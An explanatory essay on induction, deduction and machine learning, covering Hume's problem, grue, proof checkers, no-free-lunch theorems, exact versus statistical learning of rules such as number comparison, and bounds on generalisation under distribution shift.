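# Can systems that learn from data make formal logical claims, and how far do they generalise beyond that data?

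## Induction, deduction and learning from data

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs get their behaviour from examples. To make a program that tells cats from dogs, a programmer collects pictures labelled "cat" or "dog" and runs a procedure that adjusts a general-purpose program until its answers match the labels, instead of writing out rules. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are made in much the same way from enormous quantities of text. Programs made this way are inductive systems, because they fit their behaviour to examples and draw conclusions that go beyond what the examples entail.

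Logic and mathematics have a stricter standard. One counterexample refutes a claim about all whole numbers, and an inference rule that fails once in a million uses is not a rule of logic. This raises the questions of whether inductive systems can reach correct conclusions about cases unlike their examples, and whether they can produce formal logical claims, that is, sentences of a formal language that they put forward as true, valid or provable. The two questions are related because a logical rule must work on every input, including inputs unlike the examples.

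### Two kinds of inference

From "all men are mortal" and "Socrates is a man" it follows that Socrates is mortal. It follows in a strict sense, since no possible state of affairs makes both premises true and the conclusion false. Inference of this kind is deduction. Now suppose that every swan a naturalist has ever seen is white, and that the naturalist concludes that all swans are white. The premise may be perfectly true and the conclusion false all the same, as it turned out to be in 1697, the date that Calcagni, in *An Opinionated Look at Inference Rules*, gives for the discovery of black swans. This second inference is an induction. The word covers inferences to general laws and also, as Henderson, in *The Problem of Induction*, uses it, predictions about the next unobserved case. (Mathematical induction, in spite of its name, is a deductive method of proof.)

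Definitions of deduction vary. Calcagni prefers to define it by its purpose and treats certainty as an added benefit. Formal claims require the standard definition, because what matters in them is that the conclusion is certain given the premises.

In *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued that no chain of reasoning justifies an inductive conclusion. To infer that the next loaf of bread will nourish us because past loaves did, we need the further premise that unobserved cases will resemble observed ones, which Henderson calls the Uniformity Principle. We cannot prove this principle by pure reasoning, because we can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature changes, or that something falls from the clouds that looks just like snow but tastes of salt. Nor can we support it from experience, because every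 argument from past experience to the future already assumes it. Hume thought that people expect bread to nourish them out of custom, a habit of mind produced by repeated experience, and that reason has no part in it. He did not conclude that they should give up the expectation.

Philosophers have challenged both halves of this argument. Kant held that some knowledge of the world, including the concept of causation, comes before experience and makes it possible. Others accept that nobody can prove the next loaf will nourish, but try to prove that it probably will. Henderson treats this second strategy as still open, and machine learning theory adopted a similar one.

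Hume exempted mathematics from his doubts about induction. He classed "three times five equals half of thirty" as a relation of ideas, which thought alone can settle, and the claim that bread nourishes as a matter of fact, which depends on experience. But the exemption applies only to those who can work out the calculation. A learner whose only evidence about multiplication is a list of past multiplications must infer new answers from past cases, just as someone who has eaten bread before infers that the next loaf will nourish them.

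### Proofs and proof checkers

Logicians make deduction exact by moving it into a formal language, a set of strings that explicit rules generate from a fixed alphabet. These strings are called formulas. If A and B are formulas, then so is (A → B), read as "if A then B", but the string "→ A (" is not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) sets out one such language and proves that each of its formulas has exactly one reading. English sentences can have more than one. "John is married, and Mary is single, or Joe is crazy" has two readings, and whether an argument is good can depend on which is meant.

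An axiom is a formula that one accepts at the outset without proof. An inference rule permits one to write down a new formula when formulas of a certain shape are already on the page. The rule called modus ponens, for instance, permits one to write Y given X → Y and X. A proof is a finite list of formulas in which every line is either an axiom or comes from earlier lines by a rule. Here is one with three lines:

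1. A → B (axiom)
2. A (axiom)
3. B (from lines 1 and 2, by modus ponens)

If A means "12 is divisible by 4" and B means "12 is even", the proof shows that 12 is even. But the proof doesn't depend on what A and B mean. Of the four ways A and B can be true or false, lines 1 and 2 are both true only when A and B are both true, and then line 3 is true as well, so the inference is valid under any reading. The tempting inference from A → B and B to A is invalid, because when A is false and B is true, both premises are true and the conclusion is false. For example, if 6 is divisible by 4 then 6 is even, and 6 is even, but 6 is not divisible by 4.

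A system of rules is sound if it permits only valid inferences, so that no derivation leads from true premises to a false conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia proves that its own system is sound. It also proves the converse, completeness, which means that every valid argument in the language has a derivation. Soundness guarantees a true conclusion only if the premises are true, so a false axiom can still lead to a false theorem even when every step follows the rules.

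Since the rules concern only the shapes of strings, a program can apply them. To check line 3 above, it tests whether line 1 has the form X → Y, whether line 2 is the same string as X, and whether line 3 is the same string as Y. The test does not depend on what 12 is. A proof checker is a program that does this for every line and accepts the proof only if every step passes. It does not have to find proofs, which is usually the hard part. Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, separates the two jobs. Constructing a derivation may involve any amount of guesswork and search, but the checker only has to verify the result, so it can be small. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, quotes the logicians Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk as saying that a short program can verify a proof several megabytes long.

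The best-known current example is Lean. Its chief architect, de Moura (2026), describes it in *Lean* as a programming language and proof assistant with a small trusted core, called the kernel. The kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. In July 2026, Lean (2026) announced a fix for a bug that a malicious program could use to make the kernel accept a proof of any statement.

### How a network learns

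A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers in it, its parameters, which one writes together as θ. Training needs examples, each a pair z = (x, y) of an input and the desired output or label. It also needs a loss ℓ(z, θ), a number that measures how badly the network with parameters θ does on example z. In the notation of György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Statistical Learning*, the quantity that training tries to make small is the average loss over the n examples,

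L_n(θ) = (1/n) · [ℓ(z₁, θ) + … + ℓ(zₙ, θ)].

The usual way to reduce it is gradient descent. One works out, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up slightly, and then moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ_new = θ_old − η · ∇L_n(θ_old),

where ∇L_n is the list of those rates and η is the step size. Take a "network" with one parameter w that answers w·x, and one example, x = 2 with y = 6. Let the loss be the squared error. At w = 1 the answer is 2 and the loss is 16. The rate of change there is −16, so with η = 0.05 the parameter moves to 1.8, the answer to 3.6, and the loss drops to 5.76. Further steps bring w towards 3. Real networks go through the same motions with billions of parameters, on a small batch of examples at a time.

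A language model is first trained on examples that nobody has to label by hand. Its developers cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each input is a stretch of text, and its label is the token that came next. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual one. The loss is about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9. It doesn't depend on whether the text is true, so training adjusts the parameters to predict wrong sums just as it does right ones. A model trained mostly on right sums will tend to produce right sums because they are what usually comes next in its training text.

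Developers often follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts and is trained on their scores instead of on labels. Where the task allows, a program scores each attempt by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running a proof checker. The training procedure then changes the parameters to make attempts like the successful ones more probable. This does reward correctness, and a model can learn to solve problems for which it never saw a written solution. It is still learning from cases, though, because it is rewarded only on the training problems, and its behaviour on other problems depends on how what it learned generalises.

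To draw general conclusions about other inputs, theorists treat the examples as random draws from a probability distribution, called the training distribution. The real aim is then a low expected loss on a fresh draw, and the average loss over the examples is an estimate of it. György and colleagues state that, for well-behaved losses and any θ fixed in advance, the likely gap between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundred times as many examples makes it ten times smaller. Parameters chosen by training on those same examples need a more careful argument. The result proves that a conclusion about unseen cases is probably nearly right, which is close to what some of Hume's critics wanted. But it assumes that the unseen cases come from the same distribution as the seen ones, and this assumption plays the role of the Uniformity Principle. The guarantee does not cover inputs from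 other distributions, which are called out-of-distribution.

A network first learns correlations from its examples. In the loose sense common in machine learning, two features correlate when knowing one changes the odds of the other, as seeing dark clouds changes the odds of rain. Any input feature that correlates with the label can help lower the loss, and it helps just as much if the correlation is an accident of how someone gathered the examples. Researchers call such accidental correlations spurious.

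### Three senses of producing a logical claim

The phrase "produce a formal logical claim" has three senses when applied to a learned system, and they are easily confused. In the weakest sense, the system writes a well-formed formula and presents it as true or as following from premises. In a much stronger sense, its claims are correct on every input of the relevant kind. In the third sense, the system, or someone relying on it, has grounds for the claim.

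An invented example shows how these differ. Suppose a network receives a conditional between two different letters, say A₃ → A₇, together with one of those letters as an extra premise. It has to write the other letter if that letter follows, and "none" if it does not. The letters are numbered, so there are infinitely many possible inputs. Suppose also that in every training example the extra premise happens to be the letter to the left of the arrow. A network that always writes the other letter then has zero loss on the training data and on any number of new examples from the same distribution. But given A₃ → A₇ and A₇, it writes A₃. This is a well-formed formula, but the correct answer is "none", for the reason already illustrated with the number 6. The network makes claims in the weakest sense, but it is not correct on every input. György and colleagues call being correct on every input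 exact learning, a term they take from the computer scientist Dana Angluin.

Suppose the training examples include both arrangements, and the parameters happen to settle on values that give the right answer for every possible pair of letters. The network's user has only an output such as A₇ and perhaps a record of ten thousand tests without a mistake. A network that fails only when the subscripts exceed a million could have passed the same tests. The record is inductive evidence, and most people would act on it, but it doesn't show why this conclusion follows from these premises. A network can therefore be correct on every input without giving its user grounds, in the logician's sense, for its conclusions.

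The user can get such grounds if the network also writes out the three-line proof and a checker accepts it. This works with the faulty network too. A sound checker rejects that network's attempt to derive A₃ from A₃ → A₇ and A₇, but accepts its valid proofs. So a person can have excellent grounds for particular claims made by a system that is far from being correct on every input.

Pollack's paper is largely about what those grounds are. He holds that belief in a proof requires some personal experience of understanding, and that a formal proof of any interesting theorem is too long for anyone to read with understanding. He proposes understanding the checker instead, since a simple one is no harder to follow than a proof in a journal. Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis had objected in 1979 that people can only take machine-checked proofs on blind faith, whereas ordinary proofs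 gain credit slowly as mathematicians discuss and use them. Pollack accepts their description of ordinary mathematics but argues that confidence in a formal proof can grow in the same way, as other people run it through independently written checkers. This seems right, provided that people actually do the rechecking.

The checker cannot verify two things. The first is whether the formal statement means what its author claims. A program can confirm that the last line of a file follows from the axioms, but a reader who understands the definitions must confirm that this line states Fermat's last theorem. Pollack thinks no machine can settle this, because one side of the comparison is informal. The second is whether the computer itself works correctly. Trust in processors and compilers rests on induction from the long experience of many users, and Pollack grants that machine-checked mathematics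 therefore depends on knowledge of the physical world in a way that informal mathematics does not. He counts this as a philosophical shortcoming of his approach, but denies that informal proofs give certainty either, since everyone has at some time believed a proof and later seen an error in it.

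## What a finite sample cannot settle

Learning theory guarantees only a low average error on new inputs from the training distribution. It does not identify one rule as correct, because any finite set of examples fits many rules, and those rules can give different answers on unseen cases. Philosophers recognised this problem before computer scientists proved theorems about it.

### Rules that agree on the data

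The American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the best-known example in the 1950s. He defined a new word, "grue", using a fixed date, say 1 January 2100. A thing is grue if it is green and observed before that date, or blue and not observed before that date. Every emerald examined so far is green and, because it was examined before 2100, also grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the first hypothesis predicts that an emerald dug up in 2101 will be green and the second that it will be blue.

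Whether a definition mentions a date depends on which words are taken as basic, so the date in the definition of "grue" is not enough to dismiss it as artificial. Goodman made this point by adding a companion word, "bleen", for things that are blue if observed before 2100 and green otherwise. People who grew up with these two words would have to define "green" as "grue if observed before 2100, and bleen if not", so for them "green" would be the word with a date in its definition. Hume's Uniformity Principle, the assumption that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, does not decide between the two hypotheses, because both satisfy it, one with respect to being green and the other with respect to being grue. For this reason, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, mention the view that Goodman's riddle already shows the principle to be empty.

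With labelled data, one can count the competing rules, as in this example adapted from Sterkenburg and Grünwald. Suppose a learner receives the labels of five of the eight three-bit inputs: 000, 001, 010 and 100 have label 0, and 011 has label 1. It must predict the labels of 101, 110 and 111. One rule that fits the data is "at least two of the bits are 1", which gives the labels 1, 1, 1. Another is "the last two bits are both 1", which gives 0, 0, 1. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to complete the labelling, and the table lists how many correct answers each rule would score under each completion.

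| True labels of 101, 110, 111 | Correct with the guess 1, 1, 1 | Correct with the guess 0, 0, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The other six guesses have the same average. Every guess gets three answers right in one completion, two right in three completions, one right in three completions and none right in one, which makes 12 correct answers across the 8 completions. However sophisticated a learning algorithm is, it has to end with one of these eight guesses, so averaged over the completions it does no better than a coin toss.

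This is a small case of a no-free-lunch theorem. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published the general version in the 1990s: all learning algorithms have the same expected error on inputs outside the training set, if every way of labelling the inputs is given equal weight. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, Wolpert (2020) compares two scientists who choose from the same set of algorithms. Both use cross-validation, holding back part of the data and measuring how well each algorithm predicts it after training on the rest. The first scientist then adopts the algorithm with the lowest error, and the second adopts the one with the highest. Averaged over all labellings, they predict unseen labels equally well. Wolpert admits that it is hard to construct cases in which the second scientist wins, or to imagine anyone preferring that method.

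### What inductive bias adds

The theorem depends on treating all eight completions as equally probable. Each unseen label is then a coin toss, independent of the labels already seen, so more data would not help. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote a 1995 analysis by Rao and colleagues, who call this a universe "in which learning is impossible". We learn little about our own universe from the fact that all algorithms do equally badly in that one.

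Wolpert describes the uniform distribution as a tool for proving things and does not claim that the weights really are equal. But he holds that the user of an algorithm must show that the real weights favour it over its rivals, and that showing they are unequal is not enough. He adds that any two algorithms also perform equally well on average over all possible weightings. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this average again assumes equal weights, this time for the weightings themselves, and that anyone who assigns probabilities to whole universes of learning problems needs to justify doing so. They seem to be right. Their objection removes the claim that all algorithms are equivalent, but it does not supply an algorithm that works everywhere.

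A weaker theorem still holds without any averaging. For every algorithm that takes only data as its input, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. In the table, if the true labels are 0, 0, 0, a learner that guesses 1, 1, 1 gets everything wrong and a learner that always guesses 0, 0, 0 gets everything right. So every such algorithm has an inductive bias, which makes it choose one rule over others that fit the same data, and this bias determines where it succeeds.

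A bias can determine labels that the examples leave open. Suppose the learner in the three-bit example may consider only rules of the form "these particular bits are all 1". Since 011 has label 1, the rule cannot involve the first bit. Since 001 and 010 have label 0, it must involve both of the others. The only rule left is "the last two bits are both 1", which determines the labels of all three unseen inputs. Now suppose instead that the label may depend only on how many of the bits are 1. Then 101 and 110 must have the same label as 011, which is 1, and only 111 remains open. The same five examples therefore lead to label 0 for input 101 under the first bias and label 1 under the second.

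Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that we should treat most standard learning methods as functions of two inputs, the data and a model, where the model is the set of rules under consideration or a prior probability over them. Such a method can be justified relative to the model. For instance, one can prove that choosing the rule with the fewest training errors works well if the model is of a suitable kind and contains a good rule, and no such proof exists for choosing the rule with the most errors. But no particular model has an absolute justification, as *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) also stresses. A sceptic can still ask why anyone should believe the model, and the answer will usually rest on an earlier induction with its own assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald do not claim to stop this regress, but they think it describes actual research better than Hume's picture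 does, because a scientist normally defends a specific assumption about the problem at hand rather than a principle about the whole of nature.

Neural networks do well on many unrelated problems, which would be surprising if every problem needed its own specially designed bias. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, explain this by a shared preference for simplicity. They measure the simplicity of a string of data by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. At most about one string in a million has a program 21 or more bits shorter than itself, so labels chosen uniformly at random almost never have a short description. Real labels often do, and Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of several tabular datasets and two standard image datasets to well below their original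 size. They also found that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, gave much higher probability to number sequences with short descriptions, and that networks with random, untrained parameters already had a similar preference.

This is good evidence about why general-purpose learners succeed, but it does not prove that the next problem will be simple. Wolpert answers earlier arguments from algorithmic complexity by pointing out that they assume one particular weighting of the possibilities. The measure of complexity also depends on the choice of programming language, so Goodman's point about grue applies again, although the choice makes less difference as the data get longer.

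The same question about weights has come up in a dispute over whether machine learning can produce human-like AI. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024) replies to a claimed proof that this would take an infeasible amount of computation. It identifies an unproven premise in that proof: the distribution of situations and human responses can be arbitrary as long as a program can compute it efficiently. A result about arbitrary distributions does not apply to human behaviour if that behaviour has structure that a learner's bias can exploit.

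### Two standards of success

How much a finite sample settles also depends on what counts as success. In statistical learning one tries to keep the expected loss on a random example small:

L_μ(θ) = E[ℓ(Z, θ)], with Z = (X, Y) drawn from the training distribution μ.

György and colleagues define exact learning by replacing the average over inputs with the worst case:

L\*(θ) = sup over all x of E[ℓ((x, Y), θ) | X = x].

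"Sup" stands for the largest value that any input x produces (strictly, the least upper bound of these values), and the expectation covers only randomness in the label. Suppose every input has one correct answer, and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Then L\* is 0 if the network is right on every input, and 1 if it is wrong on any input. A network that is wrong on one of a million equally likely inputs has an expected loss of 0.000001 and an exact loss of 1.

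Exact learning is the same as doing well on the worst possible input distribution, provided the correct answers stay fixed. The expected loss under any distribution is an average of the losses on single inputs, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. A distribution that always draws the input with the largest loss reaches that maximum. For example, a network that errs only on the pair (7, 7) has an error rate of 100% under the distribution that always produces that pair.

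The statistical standard is much easier to meet. Take linear classifiers, which multiply each of the d numbers in an input by a weight, add up the results together with a constant, and answer 1 if the total is at least zero. Suppose that some unknown linear classifier labelled n random examples, and that the learner chooses any linear classifier that makes no mistake on them. By a classical theorem that György and colleagues cite, with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen classifier's error on fresh examples is at most a constant times

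d · log(n/δ) / n.

For d = 20 and δ = 0.01, this expression is about 0.028 with 10,000 examples and about 0.0032 with 100,000. Reducing the allowed probability of failure, δ, to 0.001 only raises 0.028 to 0.032. The bound holds for every training distribution and does not depend on the number of possible inputs, because inputs too rare to appear in the training sample are also too rare to affect the average much.

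The theorem assumes that the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*, point out that no finite record can establish this. A thousand tosses are compatible with a coin whose bias changes at toss 1,001, much as the emeralds are compatible with grue. They conclude that a machine whose only guarantee rests on such an assumption has not learned a true probability. Most researchers would not accept so strict a use of "learn", but their point about finite records is correct, and it applies to the statistical standard as well as the exact one.

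### Rules that random examples rarely separate

György and colleagues illustrate the gap between the two standards with two rules for comparing numbers. Each input is two m-bit numbers written side by side, so d = 2m. The first rule outputs 1 when the left number is at least as large as the right one. The second outputs 1 only when the left number is greater. Both are linear classifiers, since the first tests whether left − right is at least 0 and the second tests whether left − right − 1 is at least 0. The rules disagree only when the two numbers are equal.

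There are 1,024 × 1,024 pairs of 10-bit numbers, and 1,024 of them are ties, so a random pair has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being a tie. The chance that 500 random examples contain no tie is (1,023/1,024)^500, or about 61%. In that case both rules would produce exactly the same labels, so no analysis of the data could reveal which rule was used. With 50-bit numbers, the chance that a random pair is a tie falls to 1 in 2^50, or roughly 1 in 10^15. At a million random pairs per second, the first tie would take about 36 years to appear, on average.

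Biased sampling and unbalanced labels, the usual explanations for a failure to generalise, do not apply here. Random sampling gives every pair, including every tie, the same chance of appearing, and about half the labels are 0 and half are 1. A preference for simple rules doesn't help distinguish "at least" from "greater than", because the two are about equally simple.

The example is a case of a general theorem. Suppose two rules disagree on a random input with probability p. If the sample has fewer than 1/(2p) examples, then every learner fails to identify the correct rule with probability more than 1/4, for at least one of the two rules. This is because the probability that n examples all miss the inputs on which the rules disagree is (1 − p)^n, which is at least 1 − np and therefore more than 1/2 when n is below 1/(2p). When the examples all miss, the learner receives the same data under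 both rules and gives the same output, which is wrong for at least one of them. Its probabilities of failure under the two rules therefore add up to more than 1/2, so at least one of them is more than 1/4. In the example, 1/(2p) is 512 for 10-bit numbers and about 560 trillion for 50-bit numbers.

A learner that settles on the wrong rule for comparing 50-bit numbers may err only when the two numbers are equal, which happens about once in 10^15 random draws. That error rate is negligible by the statistical standard, but ties are this rare only when both numbers are random. A program that checks whether an account balance covers a payment will encounter a tie whenever someone spends exactly what is in the account.

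The theorem shows that a learner fails on one of the two rules, but this need not be the rule that matters. For example, a program that ignores the data and always returns "at least" is never wrong when "at least" is correct. György and colleagues show that learners with certain symmetries cannot favour one rule in this way. A learner has label symmetry if exchanging 0 and 1 in all the training labels exchanges them in its predictions. It has variable symmetry if reordering the bits of every training input in the same way merely reorders the input bits of the function it learns. Ordinary fully connected networks trained by gradient descent from suitable random starting values have both symmetries.

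If we swap the left and right numbers in every input of data that follow the "at least" rule, the label becomes 1 when right ≥ left. If we also swap the labels, it becomes 1 when left > right. The two swaps therefore turn data for the "at least" rule into data for the "greater than" rule, and they leave random pairs just as random as before. A learner that is symmetric under both swaps has the same probability of failing on each rule. With 500 examples of 10-bit numbers, the two probabilities add up to at least 61%, so the learner fails on "at least" with a probability of at least 30%. Because it has no preference between the two rules, the learner needs more examples.

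György and colleagues state that a similar result holds for transformers, the networks behind today's language models. Transformers treat input positions differently, so one cannot simply swap the left and right numbers. But a transformer with random starting values treats its tokens alike, and swapping the tokens 0 and 1 throughout the input also reverses the comparison, because it replaces each number k with 2^m − 1 − k. A language model already trained on large amounts of text no longer has this symmetry, so the bound does not apply to it directly. Whether its acquired bias favours the right rule has to be tested by experiment.

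### Chosen examples and queries

All these lower bounds assume random examples. If the learner only has to choose between the two comparison rules, a teacher who knows the right one can identify it with a single labelled tie. If any linear classifier might be right, the learner needs more examples, but still surprisingly few. György and colleagues consider the maximum-margin classifier, which places the boundary between the two labels as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. They prove that for every linear rule on a finite set of inputs, there is a set of at most 2d + 2 examples from which this classifier recovers the rule exactly. That is at most 42 examples for two 10-bit numbers and 202 for two 50-bit numbers. The useful examples lie next to the boundary. For the "at least" rule, these are ties, labelled 1, and pairs in which the left number is smaller by one, labelled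 0.

The examples have to be chosen carefully. When György and colleagues drew them at random from the inputs next to the boundary, the number needed for exact learning still grew exponentially with m. A well-chosen set is also specific to one rule and one learner. György and colleagues expect a multilayer network trained on the same few examples to do very poorly, and they say that finding the smallest sufficient set for a powerful learner may not be feasible. Even with good examples, gradient descent approached the maximum-margin solution very slowly in their simulations.

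Networks can nevertheless learn exactly from chosen examples under some conditions. Back de Luca, Giapitzakis and Fountoulakis (2025) prove this for binary addition and multiplication, among other tasks, in *Learning to Add, Multiply, and Execute Algorithmic Instructions Exactly with Neural Networks*. They split addition into local steps, such as adding two bits in the same column or passing a carry to the next column, and give the network one training example for each local pattern. To add two numbers, they apply the trained network repeatedly, each time rounding its output to 0s and 1s and feeding it back in. Forty training examples suffice for adding two 10-bit numbers, although there are more than a million possible pairs. The proof concerns networks of unlimited width, and it gives a correct result with high probability when the outputs of many such networks are averaged. Back de Luca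 and colleagues choose the local steps themselves, as well as the encoding that keeps these steps from interfering with one another. The network learns a small table of local rules, and applying it repeatedly extends these rules to numbers that never appeared in training.

Theorists have studied exact learning under several arrangements between learner and teacher. The oldest is identification in the limit, which E. Mark Gold published in 1967 and which comes from work on how people acquire language. The learner receives an endless stream of examples and makes a guess after each one. It succeeds if its guess eventually becomes correct and never changes again. A learner can easily do this for the comparison rules by guessing "greater than" and switching to "at least" if a tie with label 1 appears. Its final guess will be right as long as every pair eventually turns up. But there is no limit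 on how long this takes, and a learner that has not yet seen a tie cannot know whether its current guess is final.

Even this modest kind of success can be impossible when the learner sees only positive examples. Suppose the target is either some finite set of whole numbers or the set of all whole numbers, and the stream contains only members of the target. The stream can repeat the numbers already shown until the learner guesses a finite set, then add new numbers until the learner guesses the set of all whole numbers, and keep alternating this way. If the learner fails to switch at any stage, it is wrong about one of the possible targets, and if it always switches, its guess never settles.

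In Dana Angluin's models from 1987 and 1988, the learner can ask questions. In a membership query, the learner picks an input and asks for its label. In an equivalence query, it proposes a complete rule, and the teacher either confirms it or returns an input on which it is wrong. One membership query about the pair (7, 7) decides between the two comparison rules, however long the numbers are. An equivalence query also decides between them, because if the learner proposes "greater than" and this is wrong, the counterexample can only be a tie. The difficulty now falls on the teacher, who has to answer the questions. Labelling a single pair is easy for anyone who knows the rule, but confirming a proposed rule means showing that it is right on every input, and nobody has a general and practical way of doing this for a large neural network.

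### The case for demanding exactness

György and colleagues argue that AI systems for deductive reasoning should aim for exact learning, meaning correctness on every input, and that developers should stop judging them by average performance. Their main reason is that the developer of a general-purpose system does not know which inputs people will give it, so no single distribution is the right one to average over. Demanding correctness on every input at least makes sense in deduction, where the rules fix the correct answer to any well-formed problem, but it would be unreasonable in image recognition, where only examples define the correct answer. The researchers also observe, based on models from 2025 and earlier, that newer models tend to avoid the reasoning errors reported in older ones, but that people then find new errors of the same sort.

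György and colleagues answer several objections, including that present methods are working. On this view, developers keep adding data wherever a model does badly on a test, and may eventually find a set of examples that teaches the rule exactly, or at least produce models whose mistakes no longer matter in practice. György and colleagues grant that this could happen, but reply that even a very unlikely mistake is unacceptable if its consequences are catastrophic, and that progress will be faster if researchers are clear about the goal. The safety argument is strong for systems that act without supervision. It is much weaker for a program that helps a student with homework, where an error rate of one in a billion would be good enough.

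Another objection is that nobody could tell whether a network had learned exactly. Checking a network that compares two m-bit numbers may require testing all 2^(2m) inputs, which is about 10^30 for m = 50. György and colleagues reasonably reply that formal verification may improve, that a deliberate search for failures is more informative than random tests, and that a goal can be worth pursuing before anyone can confirm success. In doing so, they weaken the contrast they draw, because until verification improves, developers who adopt the exact standard will still have to rely on finite tests and will differ from other developers mainly in how they choose those tests.

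The most serious objection is that the learned part of a system need not be exact if another part catches its errors. György and colleagues accept this when problems are already stated in a formal language. In AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving mathematical theorems, a proof checker screens the learned component's suggestions, so a bad one only wastes time. But they reply that most problems are stated in ordinary language, and that a learned translator must turn these into formal statements without error. They cite a 2025 result in which such a translator was correct on 76% of problems like those in its training data and 46% of others.

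There seems to be no published reply to the position paper. Its theorems prove that some rules cannot be learned from random examples alone, but not that useful reasoning requires exactness. People reason usefully despite occasional slips in arithmetic, which is evidence that it does not. The case for exactness is strongest for tasks that have no checker, such as, currently, translating a problem from ordinary English into a formal statement.

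## What counts as going beyond the training distribution

A network that compares random numbers almost perfectly can fail often on account balances and payments because it gets ties wrong. People call this a failure beyond the training distribution. They say the same when a network can add short numbers but not long ones, or when a spam filter fails after its owner changes jobs. These failures have different causes, and a learner can avoid some of them but not others.

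### Five kinds of change

A distribution over labelled examples has two parts, the probability of each input and the probability of each label given the input, and either can change. Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with email in *A survey on domain adaptation theory*. A spam filter moved from one person's mailbox to another's receives different messages but has the same task. If the filter stays in the same mailbox but the user wants to catch hoaxes instead of spam, the messages stay the same and the correct labels change.

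The mildest change is in how often each input occurs. Someone trains a filter on office mail, in which private messages are rare, and then uses it at home, where most messages are private. If no message is more than r times as probable at home as it was at the office, and the correct labels are the same, the error rate at home is at most r times the error rate at the office. With r = 50, an error rate of 0.1% can rise to at most 5%. A learner with a low enough original error rate therefore stays accurate after such a change, and one that has achieved exact learning is unaffected.

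Other inputs have zero probability in training, such as a pair containing 5,000 when the network was trained only on pairs of numbers below 1,000. The ratio r is then infinite, so the guarantee no longer applies. The network can still be right, but only if its inductive bias happens to extend the rule correctly.

An input can fall outside the training distribution because it combines familiar parts in a new way. If the training pictures show only red squares, red triangles and blue squares, then a blue triangle has zero probability under the training distribution, even though blue shapes and triangles both appear in it. A learner can still label such an input correctly if the label depends on the parts in some regular way, but it can only guess if every combination has its own arbitrary label.

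Inputs can also be longer than any in training, such as when a network trained to add 10-digit numbers is given 20-digit ones. Longer inputs need more steps of the same procedure, so a system that has learned a single step and can repeat it will succeed.

No learner can adapt to a change in the relation between inputs and labels without some information about the change. If the task changes from detecting spam to detecting hoaxes, a perfect spam filter will be wrong about every hoax that isn't spam. Formal logic doesn't have this problem as long as the notation stays fixed, because an inference that is valid in the training data is valid everywhere. The only difficulty for formal logical claims is that the inputs can change while their relation to the labels stays the same, which statisticians call covariate shift.

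### Bounds from the distance between distributions

One might hope that a learner does nearly as well on a new distribution if this is close enough to the old one. The total variation distance between a training distribution S and a test distribution T is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same set of inputs B:

d_TV(S, T) = sup over all B of |Pr_S[B] − Pr_T[B]|.

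It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove that the test error ε_T of any rule h satisfies

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + 2·d_TV(S, T) + (difference in labelling),

where ε_S is the error on the training distribution. The last term is the average difference between the two labelling functions, under whichever of the two distributions makes it smaller. If the correct labels are fixed and the same in both places, this term is zero and the factor 2 is unnecessary. To see why, let B be the set of inputs on which h is wrong. The error of h is just the probability of B, and by definition this probability differs between S and T by at most d_TV.

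For example, suppose a network compares 10-bit numbers and is wrong only on ties, so its error on random pairs is 1/1,024, or about 0.1%. Suppose also that in use, one pair in ten is a tie chosen on purpose and the others are random. The total variation distance is then about 0.0999, and the bound without the factor 2 gives an error of at most 10.09%. This equals the actual error, so nobody could improve the bound in general.

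When the distributions do not overlap, d_TV is 1 and the bound allows an error rate of 100% or more, so it rules out neither complete failure nor complete success. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) describes evenly spaced points on a line that belong alternately to the training and the test distribution. All training points have label 0 and all test points have label 1. A learner that can only choose a threshold, with label 1 below it and 0 above, can fit the training points perfectly, but it is then wrong on every test point except possibly the first. If the test points had label 0 instead, the rule "always 0" would be right everywhere, although the inputs and the distance between the distributions would be the same.

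Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues acknowledge two other weaknesses of total variation: one cannot estimate it reliably from finite samples of arbitrary distributions, and it includes sets on which no candidate rule could err. They therefore replace it with a distance that considers only the sets on which two candidate rules disagree. One can estimate a related distance by training a classifier to tell training inputs from test inputs. The worse the classifier does, the closer the distributions are. The drawback of the improved bound is an extra term, λ, which is the smallest combined error that any single candidate rule achieves on both distributions. In the example with alternating labels, the new distance can be arbitrarily small, but λ is close to 1.

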